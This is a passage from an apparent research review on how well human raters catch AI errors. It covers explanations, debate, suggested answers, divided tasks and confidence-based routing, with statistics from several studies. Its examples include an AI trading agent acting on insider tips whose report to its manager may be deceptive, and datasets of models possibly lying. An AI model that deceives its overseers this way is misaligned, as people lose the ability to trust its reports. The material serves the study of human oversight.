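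Accuracy alone can hide a large change in how many errors people catch. In *To Believe or Not To Believe*, Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) asked 162 people to check answers that an AI system had extracted from three articles about threatened animals. The researchers deliberately made about 30% of the answers wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third had an explanation written by a model.

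The paper reports how often people were right and how often they accepted an answer. These two figures are enough to work out the catch rate, because a person who catches an error adds to accuracy without adding to acceptance, while one who misses it does the reverse:

`accuracy − acceptance = 0.3 × (2 × catch rate − 1)`

With the full article, accuracy was 85.7% and acceptance 71.5%, which gives a catch rate of 74%. The same method gives the false-alarm rate.

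| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Model's explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per correct judgement | 46 seconds | 33 seconds | 25 seconds |
| Accuracy | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 41% |
| Correct answers rejected | 9% | 16% | 2% |

The three accuracy figures are too close for the experiment to distinguish, but people with explanations caught only about half as many errors as people with paragraphs. They made up for it by accepting nearly every correct answer. If only 10% of the answers had been wrong and these rates had stayed the same, people with explanations would have been the most accurate, at 92%, compared with 89% for people with the full article and 84% for people with paragraphs. A company choosing a tool by accuracy would then pick explanations, even though people using them missed most of the errors.

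The experiment put explanations at a disadvantage because the researchers had told the model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, though it sometimes explained why an answer was wrong instead. They told participants that a different AI would check the answer and explain whether it was correct. A model told to check the answers would have caught some of the errors. The result shows how much a one-sided explanation can mislead people when they have no source to compare it with.

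For complicated answers (lists and summaries), raters were less accurate with paragraphs than with the full article, though the difference was not statistically significant. With paragraphs, they also rejected more of these answers. A short extract may not contain everything in a summary, and raters may mistake whatever it leaves out for an error.

### Does evidence work by leaving the decision to people?

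Jain and colleagues argue that evidence without a verdict makes people do the analysis themselves. Irons and colleagues say something similar, drawing on earlier research about automation. They say that automating information gathering usually helps, but that when a system also recommends a decision, people pay less attention and miss its mistakes.

This can't be the full explanation, because raw search results also leave the decision to people, and those results hardly helped in Jain and colleagues' second round. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok, 2023) argues instead that an explanation is useful only to the extent that it lets someone verify the model's answer. That better explains why the search results helped so little. A rater can verify the claim about strawberries from two quoted numbers, but may have to read several pages to find those numbers when given a list of links.

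The two accounts make different predictions about a display with both a verdict and good evidence. If the problem is the verdict itself, people should still over-rely on it, but if they mainly lack a way to check, the evidence should help anyway. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) describes an experiment with such a display. Its 308 participants answered difficult factual questions and always saw an AI system's answer, which was wrong half the time. The answer came with links to three sources, an explanation, both or neither.

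| Shown with the AI system's answer | People's accuracy when it was right | People's accuracy when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 21.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Sources and explanation | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Sources helped in both cases even though people could see the answer, so evidence can be useful without hiding the verdict. But people still followed most of the wrong answers, and an explanation cancelled most of the benefit of sources. People opened a source only about a quarter of the time. When the answer was wrong, those who opened one were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't. More careful people may have been more likely to click, so the sources may not account for the whole difference. Links can also affect people who never open them, and some participants said they distrusted answers without links.

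People read evidence more often when it is easy to reach. In *Show me the evidence*, Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026) put two documents one click away, on the same page as an AI system's verdict on a claim. Of their 208 participants, 64% opened both documents for every claim. Participants accepted correct verdicts 73.4% of the time and wrong ones 35.7% of the time, and adding an explanation made no clear difference to either rate. But explanations did reduce reading, with 55% to 57% of the people who got one opening all the documents, compared with 83% of those who didn't.

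Everyone in this experiment had the documents, so it can't show how much the documents reduced over-reliance. Participants could also choose to "do more research" instead of accepting a verdict, while a rater who has to submit a label can't avoid deciding as easily.

Experiments that withhold a model's prediction are also inconclusive. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) found that people judged wildlife photos more accurately when they learned that an AI system had left the decision to them but didn't see its prediction. But in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), clinicians who learned that a system had withheld its prediction made more false negative errors.

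In Jain and colleagues' experiment, showing raters both verdicts and reasoning made them significantly worse where the model was wrong, but showing either alone did not. It is hard to tell why, because reasoning usually reveals the verdict even when the verdict isn't shown. For example, a statement that several sources confirm a claim leaves little doubt about the conclusion. The combined display was also longer, so some raters may have skipped the quotations and gone straight to the verdict.

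The quotations may also have hinted at the verdict. The assistant chose them while working towards its own conclusion, and raters saw quotations from an output that had reached the majority verdict. Evidence raised accuracy by eight points where that verdict was right and by only 2.5 where it was wrong. The selection may have steered raters towards the model's answer, or good evidence may have been easier to find for the sentences where the verdict was right. Jain and colleagues could distinguish these explanations by showing some raters quotations from an output that had reached the opposite verdict, with the verdict removed.

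## Help from opposing arguments, suggested answers and divided tasks

A rater who sees only a model's case for one answer may not notice its flaws. Researchers have tried showing raters the case for each answer, suggesting several answers, and breaking the question into smaller ones. These methods sometimes raise accuracy, but mostly by leading people to answers the model already had right. In the largest study, people who got such help corrected far fewer of the model's errors than people who worked alone.

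### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a method in which two copies of a model argue for opposite answers and a person decides which is right. The hope is that false claims are harder to defend than true ones when an opponent can attack them. If one copy defended `[[]] * n` as a common idiom, the other could tell the rater to append to one list and print the rest, so the rater would not have to think of a decisive test.

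Early experiments gave mixed results. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) asked people who knew a long text to write one argument for the right answer to a question and one for a wrong answer. Readers who had not read the whole text were no more accurate with these arguments than without them. Extracts people had picked from the text did help, much as quotations without a verdict helped Jain and colleagues' raters at first.

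Two later studies were more encouraging. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Michael, Mahdi and colleagues had people debate questions about stories that the judge could not read, except for short quotations that the debaters revealed. Judges were right 84% of the time, compared with 74% under "consultancy", in which a single expert argues for an answer that is wrong in half of the cases. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues used language models as debaters, again with a text hidden from the judge. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help.

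*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* summarizes this research as showing that debate helps mainly when the debaters know something the judge doesn't. Knowing more than the judge can't be enough by itself, because the people who wrote the arguments for Parrish and colleagues also knew more than their readers. Still, this finding limits what the results imply for labelling, where raters can usually see the whole request and response and more often lack time or expertise.

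Consultancy is also a weak comparison because the consultant argues for the right answer only half of the time, while a company's model is usually right much more often. If a model is right 90% of the time, a rater who accepts everything it writes will score 90%, which is better than the judges did in either debate study. To be useful, debate would have to help raters find the 10% of answers that are wrong.

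### When the model is usually right

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this harder case in *Confirmation bias*. They recruited 192 people online and gave each person four questions with two answer choices, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each participant's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants knew that the model was usually but not always right.

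Each participant first gave an answer alone, then questioned the model in a chat for as long as they liked, without using the web. Half the participants also read the model's arguments for both answers before the chat.

Participants' first answers were right 55% of the time. After the chat, those who had seen the arguments were right 73% of the time and those who had not were right 69% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. The model's first answers were right 75% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by copying them, and would have saved about seven minutes per question.

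Participants who read the arguments were significantly more accurate on the questions the model had got wrong, though the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. If the whole four-point difference between the groups came from these questions, which were a quarter of the total, the arguments raised accuracy on them by about 16 points. In *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) found that opposing arguments also helped language model judges when the answering model was wrong, but did harm when it was right. Recchia and colleagues found no such harm to accuracy, but people who had read the arguments moved less towards the model's answer in general, and their final probabilities were less well calibrated.

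Even with this help, people corrected few of the model's errors. Each of the 192 participants had one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of them answered it correctly. The researchers read these 72 conversations and found that in 20, the model had simply switched to supporting the right answer. In another 12, the participant had learned nothing useful, already knew the answer, broke the rules or apparently clicked the wrong option. The remaining 40 people, about one in five of all participants, noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the right answer together from them. Looking for contradictions will work less well on a model whose mistakes are consistent.

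### Twenty minutes of research

In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time, more money and access to the web. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on similar subjects. For each question, participants gave a probability for each answer, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, updated their probabilities, researched the question online for about 20 minutes, and then gave final probabilities. GPT-4 was again right on 75% of the questions. Participants had to record their screens and were not allowed to use AI for their research. These rules made it harder to hand the work to a chatbot, as some contractors on OpenAI projects have done.

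Half of the participants also got six questions, written by GPT-4, that might help them check its answer. For example, if the choice between two Lojban sentences depended on whether "klaku" or "krixa" means "cry", the guidance was to look up each word.

| Help | People | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None, only web research | 10 | 73% |
| GPT-4's answer | About half of 106 | 74% |
| GPT-4's answer and questions to research | About half of 106 | 73% |

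The research questions didn't help. In the first wave of 67 people, those who got the questions did slightly worse, a statistically significant difference. In the second wave, which paid a $15 bonus for each correct answer, there was no clear difference. The questions may have been poor, because experts judged only about 40% of them likely to lead a non-expert towards the right answer. People who got the questions trusted GPT-4's answer less than the others did when it was right, and just as much when it was wrong.

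The ten people who never saw GPT-4's answer did about as well as the 106 who saw it. Two of the ten scored 90% and 88%, higher than anyone who saw the answer, while another two scored 50% and 58%. This group was small and recruited separately, but its results suggest that people used the model's answer more as a replacement for their own research than as an addition to it.

After their research, participants became more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, and the bonus did not prevent this. The researchers attribute the increased confidence to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. A participant who checks three claims in a wrong answer and finds them all true may feel reassured, even though the mistake is in a fourth.

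Another possible explanation is that some questions are misleading. If web pages on a subject tend to suggest the wrong answer, GPT-4 may have learned it from similar pages, and a person researching the question without a prior belief would come to favour it too. The researchers could test this by checking whether the ten people without GPT-4's answer also became more confident in its wrong answers.

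### Knowledge that people bring with them

*Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reported more hopeful results than these. People who chatted with an unreliable model answered hard questions better than either the people or the model did alone. The questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on many subjects, and from QuALITY, a set of questions about long passages that Wen and colleagues also used. Bowman and colleagues suggested that cross-examining the model helped.

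Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on MMLU questions, longer conversations were associated with worse answers. People sent an average of 4.5 messages when their final answer was right and 5.6 when it was wrong. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. This suggests a simpler strategy than cross-examining the model, in which people answer the questions they know and accept the model's answers to the rest.

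Suppose a person knows the answer to 30% of four-way questions and guesses on the others, while the model is right 65% of the time on every kind of question. The person alone will score 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.25, or 47.5%. By accepting the model's answer whenever they don't know their own, they will score

`0.30 + 0.70 × 0.65 = 75.5%`

This strategy beats both the person and the model, even though the person judges none of the model's arguments. If the model improves to 95%, the same strategy scores 96.5%, and the person adds only 1.5 points instead of 10.5. Combining knowledge this way helps as long as people know things the model doesn't, but it doesn't show that people can spot errors in subjects they don't know.

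The reanalysis can't show how much of the gain came from this strategy. Hard questions probably lead to both longer conversations and more mistakes, so cross-examination could have helped even though longer conversations ended in less accurate answers. For QuALITY, the reanalysis found no link between conversation length and accuracy, so the improvement there needs another explanation. Finding the relevant part of a long story may draw on skills that people and models have to different degrees.

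### Suggested answers and divided tasks

A model can also suggest the answers it rates most likely, instead of arguing for fixed ones. Xu and colleagues, whose test of routing on mixed tasks appeared in the previous section, tried this on the questions where GPT-5-mini was least confident. Participants saw the model's two most likely answers, each with a short explanation. On the 122 questions kept for testing, individual accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%.

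Accuracy rose by 17.4 points on questions the model had answered correctly and by 5.3 points on the others, and only the first increase was statistically significant. The researchers conclude that people mainly adopted correct suggestions and didn't learn to override wrong ones. The wrong answers outnumbered the right ones, however, so they still account for about a third of the overall gain:

`0.377 × 17.4 + 0.623 × 5.3 = 6.6 + 3.3 = 9.9 points`

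This third may be real, because the second suggestion can be right when the first is wrong. But participants tended to anchor on the first suggestion and dismiss the second, even when it was correct. Their mistakes probably also became more alike, since a majority vote improved only from 35.2% to 38.5%.

The same researchers also tried dividing each question into parts. GPT-5-mini split a question into about nine smaller ones, answered them all, and asked a person to answer those where its confidence was below 80%. It then combined the answers into a final verdict. The paper's introduction credits both kinds of help with improving accuracy, but its detailed results show that this one lowered it slightly, from 28.4% to 26.3% for individuals and from 35.2% to 29.5% for majority votes. The effects varied enormously between tasks, as the majority votes show:

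| Type of question | Questions | Unaided people | Divided task | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to look up | 20 | 45% | 55% | 30% |
| Long stories | 16 | 38% | 63% | 63% |
| Puzzles and reasoning | 46 | 28% | 26% | 26% |
| Graduate-level science | 12 | 50% | 8% | 33% |
| Very hard academic questions | 11 | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| Is this AI assistant behaving suspiciously? | 17 | 53% | 0% | 82% |

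The gain on long stories is not very informative about people, because they answered only 0.5% of the smaller questions and the final score was the same as the model's. The gain on facts is more informative, because people answered nearly half of the smaller questions and the combined result beat both the people and the model, though the test had only 20 questions.

The last row shows zero because GPT-5-mini divided up the subject of the conversation instead of the question the researchers wanted answered, which was whether an assistant was deceiving its user. If the assistant had been giving advice about gardening, people got questions about gardening. None of the questions were about deception, so even good answers to all of them couldn't produce the right verdict. A company that divided the job of judging a response could make the same mistake. A rater might check five facts in a response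 and find them all correct, but have no way to report that the response ignores what the user asked.

### What the average conceals

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested revised versions of both methods on a much larger scale. Its 416 raters gave 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items from eight datasets. The items included factual questions, choices between two chatbot replies, possibly unsafe plans for a household robot, and conversations in which a model might be lying. Three raters judged each item under each condition, and the researchers used the most common answer.

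For suggested answers, Claude Sonnet 4.6 supplied up to three candidates with reasons. The researchers shuffled the candidates and hid the model's confidence to discourage raters from just following its top candidate. For divided tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had to explain how each part related to the overall question, and the rater reviewed the final answer. These changes seem to have prevented the earlier collapse. On held-out items from Liar's Bench, one of the deception datasets, raters with divided tasks scored 48.0%, about the same as unaided raters, who scored 46.9%.

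Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 62.5% without help, 61.7% with suggested answers and 64.5% with divided tasks. Separating the items the model answered correctly from those it got wrong gives very different results. The paper reports the figures for the model's errors, and the figures for its correct answers can be calculated from the other results.

| | Model right | Model wrong | All items |
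|---|---|---|---|
| No help, items split by Sonnet's answers | 76.3% | 36.7% | 62.5% |
| Sonnet's suggested answers | 83.6% | 20.6% | 61.7% |
| No help, items split by Gemini's answers | 77.6% | 36.2% | 62.5% |
| Gemini's divided tasks | 89.1% | 21.8% | 64.5% |

The loss barely shows in the average because Sonnet was right on 65.3% of items, so a gain of one point on those items cancels a loss of nearly two points on the rest. Unaided raters corrected about 500 of Sonnet's roughly 1,370 errors, while raters with suggestions corrected about 280. But the suggestions also added about 190 right answers on items that Sonnet had answered correctly, so the net loss was only about 30 of 3,957 items.

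A company that already has Sonnet's answers gains very little from those 190 extra right answers, and it loses 220 of the corrections it was paying people to make. A perfect method for choosing between Sonnet's answer and the raters' on each item would be right 78.0% of the time with unaided raters, but about 72.4% of the time with raters who had seen Sonnet's suggestions.

Offering alternatives did not prevent over-reliance. When Sonnet's favourite candidate was wrong but another on the list was right, raters who chose from the list picked the right one only 11% of the time on Liar's Bench and 16% on Attune, a set of choices between two chatbot replies. Raters couldn't see which candidate was the favourite, so the reasons given for it presumably swayed them.

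In one case from Liar's Bench, an AI trading agent buys shares after repeated insider tips. Its report to its manager lists the tips among the information it used, so the dataset labels the report as not deceptive. All three unaided raters agreed with the label. The three assisted raters saw suggestions that included a longer argument that the report "attempts to obscure the true basis for the trade". All three called the report deceptive, although none was more than 50% confident.

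Divided tasks could mislead people in a different way. One question asked for a Danish film director born a certain number of years after two other people. Gemini's final answer was correct, but raters saw only the parts of the task, some already answered. The three raters each started from a different fact and named a different wrong director.

Divided tasks were supposed to direct people to the parts where the model was unsure. But in a dataset about cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the parts itself and left nothing blank in 86.5% of sessions. In effect, most raters were reviewing a completed answer.

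Suggested answers and divided tasks each raised accuracy by more than 30 points on questions about when law or medicine calls for treating groups of people differently, where unaided raters did badly. Neither made much difference on Attune, the dataset closest to ordinary preference labelling. Unaided raters matched the reference preference on 46% of its held-out pairs, compared with 50% for raters with suggestions and 45% for those with divided tasks. The reference was the choice of the person who had the original conversation, and raters didn't see all of that conversation, so some apparent mistakes may be reasonable differences of opinion.

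### Why the comparison is observational

The researchers call these comparisons observational because they can't confirm from their records that they assigned raters to the three conditions at random. They collected each condition in a separate online study. If more careful people happened to join one study, its results would look better even if the help made no difference. Some groups were also small. Only 11 unaided raters judged the 640 robot plans, averaging about 175 judgements per rater, so one unusually good or bad rater could shift the result.

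The researchers found and corrected two mistakes that had skewed their comparisons of aided and unaided raters. Some of the older unaided data had more than seven ratings per question instead of about three, which made unaided raters look better because more of them had voted. In the cultural dataset, software had thrown out a quarter of the unaided answers because of their formatting, but almost none of the answers from raters with divided tasks. This accounted for most of the apparent benefit of dividing those tasks.

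A difference in skill between the groups can't easily explain the main pattern, though. Weaker raters should do worse on all kinds of items, but both groups with help did better where the model was right and much worse where it was wrong, as would happen if people followed the model more often.

The size of the effect is less certain. The researchers sorted items by the answers the models gave alone. On two datasets, those models could search the web, but the assistants that helped raters could not. Some raters therefore got wrong suggestions on items classed as ones the model had answered correctly. This may help explain why suggestions lowered accuracy by 26 points on questions that required a search.

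### Why routing gained little

A company could avoid over-reliance by leaving raters unaided and deciding, item by item, whether to use their answer or the model's. Unaided raters and Sonnet made rather different mistakes. Only the raters were right on 12.7% of items, and only Sonnet was right on 15.5%. The raters were slightly less accurate overall than Gemini, but they corrected more of Sonnet's errors on seven of the eight datasets.

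The difficulty is knowing when to use the raters' answer. A rule that starts from Sonnet's answers and sometimes switches to the raters' changes accuracy by

`12.7 × share of useful switches made − 15.5 × share of harmful switches made`

A rule that switches at random lowers accuracy, because more of the available switches are harmful than useful. A rule that made half of the useful switches and 30% of the harmful ones would gain 1.7 points. The odds were worse in the study by Xu and colleagues. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of items, and judging from the overall accuracies, the model must have been right and people wrong on about 28%. To break even there, a rule had to make more than three times as large a share of the useful switches as of the harmful ones.

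Most rules depend on the model's confidence, which was only a moderate guide to whether an answer was right. For a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, Sonnet's stated confidence was higher for the right one 73% of the time and Gemini's 68%, compared with 50% by chance. On Xu and colleagues' deception tasks, GPT-5-mini's confidence did no better than chance, so adjusting the scores could not have helped.

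*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* tested 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure, and pairing of people with a model. Even when the best rule for each combination was chosen with hindsight, the result was on average 0.3 points worse than using whichever of the two sources was more accurate. One rule used the raters' answers on only 54 of 3,163 items, and made only 15 of the 418 useful switches from Gemini's answer to the raters'. The missed switches were concentrated in the tasks about safety and deception, where a model often gave the same wrong answer every time it was asked. The rule counted this consistency as confidence, so it kept the model's answer.

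Jain and colleagues' routing on factual sentences, described in the previous section, did better, perhaps because their model's confidence was a fairly good guide to its accuracy. *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) analysed 106 experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, that combined people with AI. According to Recchia and colleagues' summary, the combinations did significantly worse on average than the better of the person or the AI alone, though the experiments from 2022 and 2023 showed no clear difference.

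In that analysis, combinations of people and AI lost accuracy on average in decision tasks, such as labelling, and gained in creating content. They usually beat both partners when people were better than the AI, and fell short of the AI when it was better than people. This is a demanding comparison, because a combination that falls short of the AI may still be more accurate than unaided people, which is what matters to a company that needs a human judgement. But as models overtake raters on more tasks, more labelling will be of the kind where combinations have tended to do worse than the model.

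### Asking for a judgement before showing advice

These experiments don't show that over-reliance is inevitable, because they tested only a few designs, most of which showed people a model's conclusion, or a strong hint of it, before they gave their final answer. Companies could instead ask raters for a judgement before showing them the advice, as Tufano and colleagues suggested for code reviews. This would record the rater's independent judgement, even if the advice then changed the rater's mind.

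*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested several ways of making people think before they accept an AI system's suggestion, such as having them decide before seeing it. In an experiment with 199 people, these designs reduced over-reliance compared with showing the suggestion and an explanation. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, and people who enjoy demanding thought benefited more than others. A company that used such a design would therefore expect some complaints, and the raters who most need help would benefit less.

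Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) used a similar order with experts in *EduPanel*. Twelve people with teaching experience watched 12 educational videos and scored each from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI system's scores and reasons, recorded how far they agreed, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had secretly changed some of the AI scores by at least two points, and a check confirmed that 26 of these planted errors could be verified from the video.

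The experts could often tell planted errors from correct AI scores. In 77% of random pairs of the two, they agreed less with the planted error. On the items the researchers had not altered, the average distance between the experts' scores and the reference score fell from 0.87 to 0.73 after the experts saw the AI's comments.

This is encouraging but not strong evidence for asking experts for their own scores first. Every expert followed the same procedure, so the experiment didn't test whether they would have caught fewer errors if they had seen the AI's scores at the start. A second look at the videos might have improved their scores without any help. The person who set the reference scores had read the AI's comments, which may have brought the reference closer to the revised scores. An error of two points on a five-point scale, which anyone can check by watching the video, is also easier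 to notice than most of the mistakes discussed in this report.

In both of their studies, Recchia and colleagues also asked participants for their own judgement first, and participants still deferred to the model. In the first study, their initial answers were barely better than chance, so they had little reason to defend them. Asking first can only preserve what a rater already knows, so it should help most where unaided raters already catch a fair share of the model's errors, as they did in the study with Sonnet and Gemini.

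In that case, the first judgement is useful even if nobody knows whether to trust it over the model's. Suppose a company sends every item on which only one of Sonnet and the raters is right to an expert who is right 90% of the time. For two-way questions, it can find these items by looking for disagreements. Applying the same rates to all the items gives this:

| | Both right | Only one right | Accuracy after the expert's check |
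|---|---|---|---|
| Raters answer before seeing suggestions | 49.8% | 28.2% | 75.2% |
| Raters answer after seeing suggestions | 54.6% | 17.9% | 70.7% |

When raters answer without seeing Sonnet's suggestions, the expert has more to check, but the labels end up 4.5 points more accurate. Raters who have seen the suggestions agree with Sonnet more often, including when it is wrong, and those errors never reach the expert. A company could still show the suggestions after recording each rater's first answer, and treat a changed answer as another reason to check the item.

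*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* proposes asking first and showing evidence without the verdict as designs to test next. It recommends testing both on wrong answers that the model gives with high confidence, because a system that sends people only the doubtful items would never show them these errors.
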